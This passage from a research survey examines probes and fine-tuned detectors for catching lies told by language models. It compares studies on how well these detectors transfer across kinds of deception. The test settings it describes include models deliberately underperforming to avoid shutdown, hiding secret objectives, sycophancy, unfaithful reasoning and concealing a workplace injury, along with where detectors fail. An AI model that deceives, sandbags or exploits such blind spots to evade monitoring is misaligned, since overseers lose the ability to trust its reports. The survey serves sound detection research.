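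The second set, **expectation-inverted lies**, pairs true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, like the one in instructed pairs. Because the user now expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie and a false one as honest. This labeling is odd because the true statements are not lies by the usual definition, so a perfect lie detector should fail this test. Von Klinski and colleagues would reverse these labels, going by whether each statement is true.

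Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type of lie it was trained on. The probes trained on the five statement types transferred well to each other's types, with the definitional probe reaching 0.99 on empirical statements. They also transferred well to most of the role-play, insider-trading and deliberate-underperformance tests that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, but their AUROC fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. The sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional statements, and the expectation-inverted probe averaged about 0.28 on the five types, as one might expect from its reversed labels.

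A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every domain, about as well as the best single-domain probe for each. Llama's activations therefore contain a direction that works for both factual statements and sycophantic lies, although training on either alone did not find it.

### When two probes point the same way

Researchers usually compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Several papers have found low cosines and concluded that truth has no common direction. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, report that correctness probes for different tasks have little in common. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared correctness directions for three question sets in five models. No cosine was above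 0.31, and most were between -0.17 and 0.17.

Ying and colleagues think that the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure. They use the Mahalanobis cosine,

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. It describes how much the activations vary in each direction. Put more simply, the formula gives the correlation between the scores that the two probes assign to the same test answers. The ordinary cosine counts all dimensions equally, including those that barely vary from one answer to the next and so barely affect anyone's score. In these data there are thousands of them, because most of the variation lies in fewer than 100 of Llama's 8,192 dimensions.

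Suppose activations have a variance of 100 in one dimension and 0.01 in another, and two probes have directions u = (1, 5) and v = (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is −24/26, or −0.92, which suggests that the probes are nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is 99.75/100.25, or 0.995. The probes differ only in the dimension where activations barely vary, so they would rank almost all answers alike.

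For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and compared the two probes using a cosine similarity that takes the second dataset's covariance into account. They then checked how well this similarity predicted the first probe's AUROC on the second dataset. In a linear fit, it explained 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. For example, the definitional and empirical probes have an ordinary cosine near zero even though they transfer almost perfectly.

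In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) found the same pattern in three models and 24 datasets, some of them unrelated to truth. R² was always above 0.93, whereas with the ordinary cosine it fell as low as 0.06. Their explanation for the close fit assumes that the two classes are equally common and the scores follow bell curves, as in the negation example. If the probe trained on the second dataset separates its classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is about d/√(4 + d²), where d is again the distance between the classes in the first probe's scores. As d increases from 1 to 2, the cosine rises from 0.45 to 0.71 and AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.92. Both curves flatten at similar rates as d grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

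Low ordinary cosines are therefore poor evidence against a general direction. But Azizian and colleagues have a stronger argument, because they also tried mixtures of probes and of tasks. These did not fix the transfer problem, and a better measure of similarity can't explain that failure. The Mahalanobis cosine also needs labelled examples from the new dataset, both to estimate the covariance and to train the second probe. Researchers can use it to explain why a detector missed a kind of lie they have already collected, but not to predict whether the detector will catch a kind they haven't.

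### Separating general directions from specific ones

Ying and colleagues next tried to isolate directions from each end of their spectrum. Their procedure, Stratified INLP, builds on iterative nullspace projection, a method of removing information from activations one direction at a time:

1. Train a probe on all domains together and record its direction w.
2. Remove that direction from every activation vector h by replacing h with h − (w·h / w·w)w. The old probe now gives every answer the same score.
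3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat to get several general directions at right angles to one another.
4. Remove the directions shared by smaller groups of domains in the same way.
5. Train probes on one domain at a time, using only the activations that are left.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. Later general directions also worked across the domains. The directions from the last step were accurate on their own domain and mostly close to chance on the others. This supports one part of the argument for broad training, namely that a domain has its own directions that separate its examples well, so a probe trained only on that domain may rely on them instead of a general direction.

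In another experiment, the team erased everything that a linear probe could use to classify statements in one domain, then retrained probes on the other domains. Those probes still worked on their own domains, but their transfer collapsed for some domains and survived for others. The researchers then fitted a model of how many directions each group of domains shares. It assigned the most capacity to directions shared by three to six domains, and comparatively little to any shared by all. They call this structure "patchwork" and say that a lack of diverse training data is not the only reason for failed transfer. Directions shared by several domains are more general than cues peculiar to one source, but they could still miss a new kind of lie.

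They also tested whether the model uses these directions when it answers, by steering it, which means adding a multiple of a direction to its activations as it runs. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured how steering Llama 3.1 8B changed the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a plausible wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which worsens the odds by about 7%. The domain-specific direction for sycophancy lowered it even more. These effects are small, and testing on factual questions favours directions learned from facts.

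A detector only needs a direction that correlates with lying, even if the model doesn't use that direction. But Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may fail at steering because it is a sum of specific ones. If so, it may also fail to detect kinds of lies that none of those specific directions capture.

### A direction that exists and a direction that training finds

The joint probe shows that one direction can work for every kind of truth and lie in the collection, but not that training on only some of those kinds would find it. The probe's training data included sycophantic and expectation-inverted examples, the two kinds on which the factual probes had failed, so its results on them don't measure generalization to unseen kinds.

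A probe trained on many sources can also succeed on all of them when they have nothing in common. Suppose lies and honest answers in each of ten sources are 6 standard deviations apart along a single direction, and the ten directions are at right angles to each other. Adding the directions gives a single probe. Along the sum, lies and honest answers in each source are 6/√10, or 1.9, standard deviations apart, so AUROC is 0.91 on all ten. On an eleventh source, whose direction is at right angles to the other ten, AUROC is 0.5. A space of 8,192 dimensions can easily contain this many separate directions.

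The real data are more encouraging than this. A definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements, which would not happen if the directions were unrelated, so factual statements of different types clearly share something. What they share may not extend to lies told under social pressure, which Ying and colleagues tested directly. In the chat versions of Llama, probes trained on factual types reached an AUROC of only 0.62 on sycophantic lies in the 70B model and 0.59 in the 8B model. In the base versions, which have not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, they reached 0.74. Ying and colleagues conclude that detecting sycophantic lies reliably still requires including them in the training data.

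The gap between base and chat models suggests that the later training moved sycophancy away from other falsehoods in the activations. Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the probes had a heavier penalty on large weights. If the change is real, the range of lies a detector catches depends partly on how the developer trained the model, so a direction that covers many kinds in one version may cover fewer in the next.

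These factual probes are still a hard test of broad training, because bare statements about triangles, capitals and novels differ much more in subject than in the reason for saying something false. A fairer test would train on several kinds of lie and hold out sycophancy. The leave-one-source-out experiment by Al Zami and colleagues comes closer, but none of its six sources contained sycophantic lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the largest recent support for broad training, with 28 families of data, and also report transfer to settings outside their training set.

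Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data available, but warn that "coverage is never guaranteed" because a new kind of deception may still evade a broadly trained detector. Their erasure experiment suggests that most directions are shared by only some domains. If so, adding a source helps with an unseen lie when that source and the lie happen to share a direction, which nobody can check without examples of the lie.

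## The view that mixed training fits each source separately

If most directions are shared by only a few kinds of lie, a detector could learn every kind in its training mix and still miss a new kind. According to the patchwork view, mixed training usually has this result. The best evidence comes from Hopkins and colleagues, whose detectors became very good at detecting the half of the lies they were trained on but improved little on the other half.

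The experiment was meant to rule out a common explanation for failed transfer. Many earlier detectors were trained on off-policy lies, meaning text that the model under test did not write, and may have learned features that that model's own lies lack. Hopkins and colleagues therefore had open-weight models produce their own lies and fine-tuned the same models to detect them. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

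### Twelve settings and a belief check

The team built 12 settings that give a model some reason to say something false. Most of them fall into six kinds:

| Kind | How the falsehood comes about |
|---|---|
| Factual lies | Under pressure, such as a job as a family's spokesperson, the model denies a fact that it states correctly when asked neutrally |
| Deliberate underperformance | The model hides an ability, for example by choosing a bad chess move after a warning that a high rating means shutdown |
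| Unfaithful reasoning | Examples teach the model that a star marks the right answer. It then picks a wrong starred answer and justifies it without mentioning the star |
| Role-play | The model speaks for a company, continues a conspiracy theorist's essay or writes disinformation |
| Sycophancy | The model abandons its stated belief to agree with the user |
| Self-sycophancy | The model judges a message differently when the message is presented as its own |

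There were also debates in which the system prompt ordered the model to lie. Anyone who can read the prompt can easily detect these lies. The team also added off-policy data from existing collections to see whether more variety would help.

The factual and role-play scenarios come from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which separates honesty (saying what you believe) from accuracy (believing what is true). Its main finding was that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

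To check what the model believed, Hopkins and colleagues compared each answer it gave under pressure with its neutral answer. If the two conflicted, they challenged the model with a question such as "Are you sure?" to test whether it would stand by its neutral answer. GPT-5 then reviewed these candidate lies and changed about 25% of the labels.

The changes were very uneven. GPT-5's review changed 46% of the self-sycophancy labels, close to the 50% disagreement expected between two people labelling by coin toss. Either the original labels or GPT-5's were therefore little better than random for this kind, or the kind has no clear boundary.

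The evidence for trusting GPT-5 as a judge is thin. The team compared five judge models with one human annotator, using about ten examples per category. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on all the sycophancy examples, 90% of the underperformance examples, 80% of the factual lies and 70% of the unfaithful reasoning. Eight agreements out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate from about 44% to 97%. The comparison also left out self-sycophancy, where a check was most needed.

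GPT-5's instructions also defined lies more broadly than usual. It was told not to infer intent and to count exaggerations, omissions and technically true but misleading statements as lies. Some of the "lies" in the data may therefore contain nothing that the model believed to be false.

### What training added

The team chose Google's Gemma 3 models as detectors because they had room to improve. When simply asked whether an answer was a lie, the 27-billion-parameter version had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question. Each fold had roughly 5,000 training examples, half of them lies. Training ran for up to five passes through the data and ended early if the validation score stopped improving.

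AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but stopped rising at 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out kinds. Further training passes did not close the gap.

The detector's 0.70 to 0.75 should be compared with the same Gemma model's prompted score on the held-out kinds, which it barely beat. Comparing it with the starting figure of 0.60 would make the gain look respectable, but that figure is the untrained score on the kinds used for training. The baseline should also use the best available wording of the question. The team tried first-person questions ("Did you lie?") and third-person ones about "the AI in this conversation", each with and without a detailed definition of lying, and third-person questions worked better for every model.

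Hopkins and colleagues also trained detectors on single kinds of lie, and found that combining datasets did not improve transfer. Most of the gain came within the first 50 training steps (400 examples, or less than a tenth of one pass through the data), and it did not carry over to kinds of lie outside the mix. A model that improves so much so quickly has probably picked up simple cues or learned to use information it already contained. Simple cues are the likelier explanation, since the gain did not transfer.

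This is the most direct evidence against broad training so far, but the mix wasn't very broad. It covered six of 12 settings, and several of the 12 are variants of each other. Liu and colleagues saw transfer improve as they raised the number of tasks to 14, although they were detecting errors rather than lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 28 families of data and found that scores on unfamiliar tasks kept improving up to 153,000 examples.

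### Could noisy labels explain the gap?

Wrong labels lower a detector's measured score even when the detector is right. Suppose that a fraction ε of the lies and the same fraction of the honest answers have the wrong label, at random. A detector with a true AUROC of a then has a measured AUROC of

a(1 − 2ε) + ε.

If one label in five is wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 will appear to have 0.71, which is within the range that Hopkins and colleagues found on held-out kinds. So label noise could in principle make a fairly good general detector look worse than it is.

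The trouble with this defence is the score on the trained kinds. With the same amount of noise, even a perfect detector would measure only 0.80, yet the detectors reached 0.95. Random errors there can't have affected more than about 5% of labels. Unless the held-out kinds had much worse labels, random noise does not explain the gap. (The 25% of labels that changed were mistakes in the earlier version, or at least GPT-5 thought so, and are not an estimate of the errors that remained.)

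Systematic labeling errors could partly explain why the detector seems to fit each source separately. If GPT-5 tends to label a certain sort of agreement as a lie, the detector can learn that error and score well on new examples of the same kind, but the error wouldn't help it judge chess moves. Retraining without the self-sycophancy data would be an easy first check.

Cooney and colleagues found label noise in the Harm Pressure setting of Liars' Bench too, so the problem isn't peculiar to this dataset.

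### Which lies transferred to which

Transfer averaged 0.70 to 0.75 but varied with the kinds of lie involved. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms. A detector trained on a setting called ASCII capability denial transferred well to deliberately bad chess, and the team notes that both involve a claimed inability. However, detectors trained on other kinds of lie could hardly detect deliberate underperformance, and training on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

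Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. On this view, a sycophancy detector learns what agreement looks like, and an underperformance detector learns what denials of ability look like. If so, some of the 0.70 to 0.75 may come from similar kinds of lie that fell on opposite sides of the split, and the result for a truly new kind of lie would be even worse.

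Detectors' failure to transfer between factual lies and role-play fits this account less well than it first appears. In one factual example, the model represents a well-known family and denies that a relative went to prison. The drug-recall example of role-play is also a public relations job in which a user asks about bad news. If transfer depended on surface similarity, a detector trained on one should do well on the other. Other role-play tasks, such as continuing an essay, look different and may be responsible for the failure. But surface similarity explains little if researchers judge it after seeing which pairs transferred. A fairer test would rank the pairs by similarity before measuring transfer.

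EleutherAI similarly interprets the inverted scores of its linear probes as a sign that a real signal of lying in one setting may play a different role in another. This suggests the problem is not limited to fine-tuned detectors.

### Why the detectors may have failed

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations, which lead to different predictions about the effect of adding more sources. They did not test the explanations against each other.

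**The model may lack information about why it gave the answer.** In the unfaithful reasoning setting, one process in the model may pick the starred answer while another writes the justification from the content of the question. If the two don't exchange information, the second has no access to the star's effect on the answer. The model then makes up a plausible reason, as people sometimes do, without concealing anything. The detector has the same weights as the model that wrote the answer, so it may be equally unable to identify the star's effect. Even detectors trained on unfaithful reasoning missed some of it. Cooney and colleagues also report failures of introspection in Llama 3.3 70B.

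The team cites the success of third-person questions as further support, since a model judging a transcript does not need to introspect. But the prompts also differed in format. The basic third-person prompt let the model write out its reasons and give a score from 1 to 100, whereas the basic first-person prompt required a single letter. Some of the advantage may come from being able to write out reasons. The team also suggests that a model in the middle of a role-play may simply stay in character.

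If this explanation is right, adding more sources of unfaithful reasoning would only teach the detector more surface cues, because the labels refer to something it can't observe. Adding other kinds of lies wouldn't help it detect unfaithful reasoning either. But the explanation doesn't account for failures to transfer between lies the model knows it is telling, as when it plays the drug company's spokesperson and has the real reason for the recall in its prompt.

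**Some of the lies may not be deliberate.** Following Smith and colleagues, the team suggests that a model with little confidence in its answer may change it because of how the question is framed, without intending to mislead anyone. The unstable sycophancy labels are consistent with this, as is a forum post, *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, which describes training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. Training on true and on false reasoning usually had nearly the same effects on later behaviour, and even training on statements that contradicted the models' knowledge led to little dishonesty elsewhere. If these models have no general disposition to deceive, a detector may have nothing general to find. However, the post is about what makes models lie, and a detector could still work if separate lies leave a similar trace.

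If this explanation is right, a detector trained on ten sources of reflexes would learn ten separate reflexes. Whether any of the sources contain deliberate lies would matter more than how many sources there are. A detector trained on several kinds of deliberate lie might transfer well, but an experiment made up mostly of reflexes would not show this.

**The context may change what the model believes.** A model that plays a spokesperson may hold the spokesperson's beliefs while it is in character. An in-character answer that contradicts its neutral answer would then be mislabeled as a lie, and the detector would learn to detect the change in context.

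In this case, adding more role-play could do harm by reinforcing the wrong cue, and combining it with real lies would train the detector to detect two different things. But a detector that had learned to spot pressure in general should have transferred between many of these settings, because in several of them the lie comes from a pressured prompt and the honest answer from a neutral one. The detector didn't transfer this way, so whatever it learned about context must have been narrower than pressure in general.

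Von Klinski and colleagues partly test this view with their false-belief personas. To remove the clue in the prompt, they placed the true and the false answer after the same persona description. A probe on the question "Did you lie?", trained on instructed lies, had an AUROC of 0.901 when the prompts differed and 0.328 when they were the same. The probe very much appears to respond to context.

But von Klinski and colleagues' own probe reached its 0.976 on this harder version. The assistant's ordinary belief therefore seems to remain in the activations while the model plays someone who rejects it. That weakens the third explanation, at least for well-known facts. It may not hold for the spokesperson, whose only source for the truth about the recall is the prompt.

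The three explanations are reasons this particular mix might have failed, and in two of them much of the problem is what was counted as a lie. None of them implies that a varied mix of deliberate, correctly labelled lies would fail to transfer.

### A patchwork, or nothing added?

A probe has no ability to detect lies before training, so any ability it shows on a new kind of lie must come from its training data and the activations. A fine-tuned language model's score on a held-out kind combines the effect of training with whatever ability the model already had.

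A detector that consisted only of separate fits to each source should score about 0.5 on a kind of lie unrelated to any of them, so the figure of 0.70 to 0.75 doesn't show that the whole detector works this way. Only the part that training added seems to, since training raised AUROC by 0.35 on the kinds of lie in the mix and by very little on the rest.

This small net change could hide two larger ones. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have damaged the model's more general ability to recognize lies while teaching it the patterns of their settings. Training might also have slightly improved the general ability, with the damage cancelling the gain. Scores for each held-out kind before, after and at several points during training would help distinguish these possibilities.

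The experiment could not have shown much with the largest models, because Qwen3-235B's prompted AUROC was already 0.98 to 0.99, so training could add at most 0.02. The team calls its results with larger models inconclusive. Prompted baselines are also strong in other settings. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that censored models asked to classify their own answers came close to an upper bound on detection. If varied training data doesn't improve on a model that already performs this well, that isn't evidence that variety is useless.

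For Gemma, by contrast, training raised the score almost to the maximum on the kinds of lies in the mix, so neither the model's size nor the fine-tuning method prevented it from learning. It learned the wrong things, or at least things too narrow to help with other kinds of lies. This is evidence for the patchwork view, but it comes from one family of models and one training task.

LoRA itself is probably not the cause, since EleutherAI reports that the team that overtook it in Aletheia's Quest used a LoRA fine-tune along with extensive prompting. A quite different experiment suggests that the training task may matter more.

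Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one, which made 770 examples. A follow-up question then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. None of the examples involved a hidden goal.

The team tested the model on four long tasks in which the system prompt gave it an objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In one, the model had to book flights for a group of visitors using only American Airlines, however expensive. Before the fine-tuning, the model always denied having a hidden objective. Afterwards it nearly always admitted to one, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the runs without one. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted to with the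 share of its confessions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98.

So fine-tuning on one simple kind of falsehood can carry over to a very different situation. But F1 depends only on the answer the model gives, while AUROC also reflects how likely it was to give a different one. A model that always denies having a secret objective has an F1 of 0, but its AUROC could already be high if it is slightly more likely to admit to an objective whenever it has one. Li and colleagues may therefore have made the model more likely to report information it already had, whereas Hopkins and colleagues were trying to improve its ability to tell lies from honest answers. The secret objective was also written in the prompt, and the fine-tuned model reported it whether or not it had carried it out. The result also doesn't support mixing sources, because all 770 examples came from a single narrow source.

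## The view that different lies need different detectors

If training on one kind of lie mostly helps detect that kind, an organization could train a separate detector for each kind it expects instead of one general detector. Natarajan and colleagues recommend this, advising anyone who deploys probes to decide which lies would do the most harm, write training instructions for those lies, and test the probes on matching scenarios. Their experiments also suggest that some kinds of variety in the training data matter much more than others.

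### Sixteen instructions to deceive

Natarajan and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, with the instructions from the blue whale example as the default pair. The team took 16 more specific types of deception from a 1991 book on human performance, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a pair of instructions for each. Six of them, paraphrased:

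| Type | Honest instruction | Deceptive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| White lie | Answer plainly, even if the truth is a little unwelcome | Tell a pleasant lie to spare someone's feelings |
| Evasion | Answer directly | Deflect or change the subject without outright lying |
| Concealment | Be open about the basis for a claim | Hide how you know something, or leave out context |
| Pressure | Tell the truth even when it is inconvenient | Give the convenient answer, even if it is wrong |
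| Backstab | Say the same thing to every audience | Say what the listener wants to hear |
| Overt lie | State the fact as given | State the opposite |

The other ten are exaggeration, bluff, pretense, trick, impersonation, counterfeit, forgery, false alarm, hoax and partial truth. The team also wrote 34 pairs that reword the plain contrast between honesty and dishonesty, and seven control pairs about harmless behaviour such as joking.

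Some of these types need not involve a lie. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) sorts deception into fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion (misleading people with true statements), and notes that benchmarks overwhelmingly target fabrication. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) gives an example of pragmatic distortion. When an examiner asked a Mr. Bronston whether he had ever had accounts in Swiss banks, he replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it hid that he had also had personal accounts. A probe that responds only to false statements would miss his answer, so detecting such answers requires a different detector.

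The probes were tested on ten sets of answers that Gemma itself wrote. Five came from the MASK benchmark: lying with an incentive, lying about world knowledge under pressure, doubling down on such a lie, continuing a deceptive text and writing disinformation. Three came from Liars' Bench: the convincing game, harm-pressure choice and instructed deception. The other two covered deliberate underperformance and fictional scenarios with an incentive to lie.

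### Variety of topic and variety of motive

Before comparing the 16 types, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out which choices in training matter. They varied the instruction pair, the layer, the tokens to average over and the facts that the model states. The facts came from 12 datasets with different subjects and structures, such as comparisons, causal chains and negations. One dataset contained no facts at all, only the activations at the chat template's own tokens. An analysis of variance then estimated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained:

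| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Variance is in squared units, which makes the contrast look larger than it is. In Gemma, the instruction pair explains 28 times as much variance as the facts do, but its typical effect on AUROC is about five times as large. If the scores of all 2,000 probes had a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard deviation would be about 0.084 for the averages of different instruction pairs and about 0.016 for the averages of different sets of facts.

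This is still a big difference, and it affects what counts as a diverse training mix. Suppose a team trains a detector on lies about whales, battles and chemical elements, all told because the prompt orders the model to deceive. These lies vary in topic but share one motive. Adding lies told to spare a user's feelings or protect an employer would vary the motive too. Ying and colleagues' results fit this distinction, since their probes for five types of factual statement transferred well to one another but poorly to sycophantic lies.

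Al Zami and colleagues tested something close to variety of topic. For their role-play direction, every character answers the same 30 questions, all asking for workplace advice. They kept the characters and added questions. With 30 extra questions in the original style, the average AUROC on five datasets was 0.904. With 30 drawn at random from a more varied set, the median was 0.890, and pooling all 150 questions gave 0.881. Variety that left the characters unchanged did not help, though this wasn't a pure test of topic because the varied questions also differed in format and in who was deceiving whom.

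The 70.6% figure is weaker evidence about motive than it appears. It covers every change to the instruction, including changes to its wording alone. It also depends on how widely the researchers varied each choice, and a few instructions that produce useless probes would raise it. Most of the 16 types describe how to deceive rather than why. The experiment shows that the instruction matters far more than the facts, but it doesn't show which part of the instruction matters.

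### What a matched probe gains

On the ten test sets, the default probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The single probe that did best on a small validation set reached 0.721. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best of the 16 specialized probes for each test set, the mean rose to 0.797. Probes trained on part of a test set and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Matching the type of deception closed roughly a third of the gap between the default probe and probes trained on the test source itself, although the latter may have scored higher partly because they learned quirks of the dataset.

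The gain from picking a specialized probe varied greatly:

| Test set | Default probe | Best specialized probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Lies about world knowledge under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The figure of 0.797 is inflated because the team chose the best probe for each test set by its score on that same test set. Suppose all 16 probes were equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.72 on every test set, and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.04. The highest of the 16 scores would then average about 0.79, even with no specialization. Chance variation of that size is plausible for a test set of 200 answers, although the probes' chance errors would be partly correlated because they score the same answers. Choosing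 the best probe also required labels, which nobody has for lies they haven't yet caught.

To check whether the differences between probes were due to luck, Natarajan and colleagues split each test set in half, picked the best specialized probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. Over ten random splits, the chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, and in the top three 67% of the time, so the differences are partly real. The rankings were least stable for doubling down on a lie, with a correlation of only 0.20 between the two halves, so the large gain on that test set is among the least trustworthy. An organization that had half a dataset of labelled lies could also train a probe on them, which would probably work better than choosing one of the existing probes.

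The second check did not need labels to choose a probe. The team made 16 new test sets by telling the model to engage in one type of deception or to avoid it, using different wording from the training instructions. The matching probe ranked in the top three on 8 of the 16 sets, compared with about three expected by chance, and it beat the default probe on 12. Its AUROC was 0.999 for evasion, 0.993 for hoaxes and 0.989 for forgery. But many other probes also did well on those three, and Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent. The model was also told to deceive in all 16 test sets, so the results show that a probe can recognize a type of instructed deception when the instruction is reworded, which is much easier than recognizing the same type in a model that nobody told to deceive.

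The largest gain in the table may instead come from a flaw in the default probe. In one example, the prompt casts Gemma as a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The default probe flags a truthful answer as deceptive, while the overt-lie probe does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, the remedy could be one better probe instead of a special one for lies under pressure. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained partly on orders to answer incorrectly averaged an AUROC of at least 0.900 across 15 false-belief personas in each of three models. Those personas are all role-play, though, so the result doesn't show that one probe is enough for other kinds of lie.

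### A few shared signals

Sixteen names for deception need not mean sixteen signals in the model. Natarajan and colleagues compared the scores that their probes gave to the same answers and grouped the probes whose scores rose and fell together:

| Group | Probes | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| 2 | Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, pressure | 0.53 |
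| 3 | Backstab, hoax, pretense | 0.59 |
| 4 | Counterfeit | – |

The seven control probes formed a separate group. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the 16 instructions correspond to fewer than 16 directions for deceptive intent. Ying and colleagues similarly found directions shared by some domains but not all. The pressure probe did best on lies about world knowledge, and the concealment probe did best on deliberate underperformance. Both belong to group 2, so two of the clearest examples of specialization may come from variations on one signal.

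The groups don't closely match the meanings of the instructions. The counterfeit instruction is to make up sources or evidence to support claims, and the forgery instruction is to fabricate details or evidence to seem more credible. These are nearly synonymous, yet the forgery probe behaves like the probes for evasion and white lies, while the counterfeit probe is in a group by itself. Differences in wording probably explain some of this. Because of the mismatch, a person who picks a detector by the name of the lie could easily pick the wrong one.

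If kinds of deception share signals, a specialized detector might not need its own training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tested probes trained only on role-play lies and restricted to between 8 and 15 principal components, directions along which the role-play activations vary strongly. With this restriction, AUROC on an insider-trading test rose from 0.706 to 0.929, against 0.936 for a probe trained on that test's own data. On deliberate underperformance it rose from 0.606 to 0.832, against 0.869. So the role-play data already contained most of what the probes needed. But choosing the components required labelled examples of the lie to be detected, and only five components were used for more than one of the three test sets. When a language model instead chose components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without labels from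 the test sets, AUROC was 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on underperformance.

### Fabrication, omission and exaggeration

Moustafa and colleagues compared kinds of deception by how they distort the truth. They used DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 examples divided about equally between fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They trained probes for Mistral Small 3.1 24B with no DolusChat data, with each kind separately and with all three, then tested them on four Liars' Bench datasets. They read the activations at two depths, 20% and 66% of the way through the network. This table gives the training data that worked best in each case:

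| Test set | At 20% depth | At 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Exaggeration | Fabrication |
| Gender-Secret | No DolusChat | No DolusChat |
| Harm-pressure choice | Fabrication | Omission |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Omission | Omission |

The full mixture never came first, and at 20% depth it had the lowest average. This is weaker evidence for separate detectors than it may seem, because each training run used only 1,000 DolusChat examples, so the mixture had about a third as many examples of the most useful kind as a set made up entirely of that kind. The team also didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant. The best training set changed with depth on two of the four test sets, which could as easily be due to chance as to real differences between lies.

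Moustafa and colleagues also propose that a model represents a fabrication as roughly the opposite of a false denial of knowledge. They base this on the inverted scores for the harm-pressure knowledge report. But lies in that dataset are far more likely than honest answers to be denials, so a probe that gives low scores to any denial would also produce inverted scores.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

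Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies a model was instructed to tell with lies it told without instruction. In both settings, a prompt gave Llama 3.1 70B a scenario and a fact, and a user then asked about the fact. The instructed prompts told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit, while the spontaneous prompts gave it only a reason to deceive. In one spontaneous scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a failed guard on a press has injured a worker, and reporting the failure would bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. The user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the spontaneous answers were deceptive.

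Luikham compared the directions from honest to deceptive activations in the two settings. The cosine was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, when chance would give about 0.011. Probes also transferred:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

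Instructed and spontaneous fabrication are supposedly different kinds of deception, but they overlap considerably. Steering also supports this, since adding the instructed fabrication direction to the activations raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100.

Transfer was still better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the reverse. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that detects them also detects more obvious ones. Another possible explanation is that the judge's imperfect labels kept the probe from relying on peculiarities of the setting. The 0.918 also depended on finding a good configuration. It came from training at the last prompt token and testing on the answer at layer 35, while the same method had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 at layers 20 and 25. Because the results come from one model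 and from scenarios written by another, GPT-5 mini, they don't establish how much the two kinds of deception overlap in general. They suggest that it is worth including training scenarios that give the model a motive to deceive without instructing it to.

### When nobody knows which lie to expect

The main objection to specialized detectors is that an organization can train them only for lies it has thought of. For example, it may deploy a probe for concealment because it worries that a model is hiding its abilities, when the model actually exaggerates how well it tested its own work. In response, Natarajan and colleagues propose running several specialized probes together.

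The simplest way to combine them is to raise an alarm whenever any probe does, but then their false alarms add up. If k probes each flag 1% of honest answers, and their errors are independent, together they flag

1 − 0.99^k.

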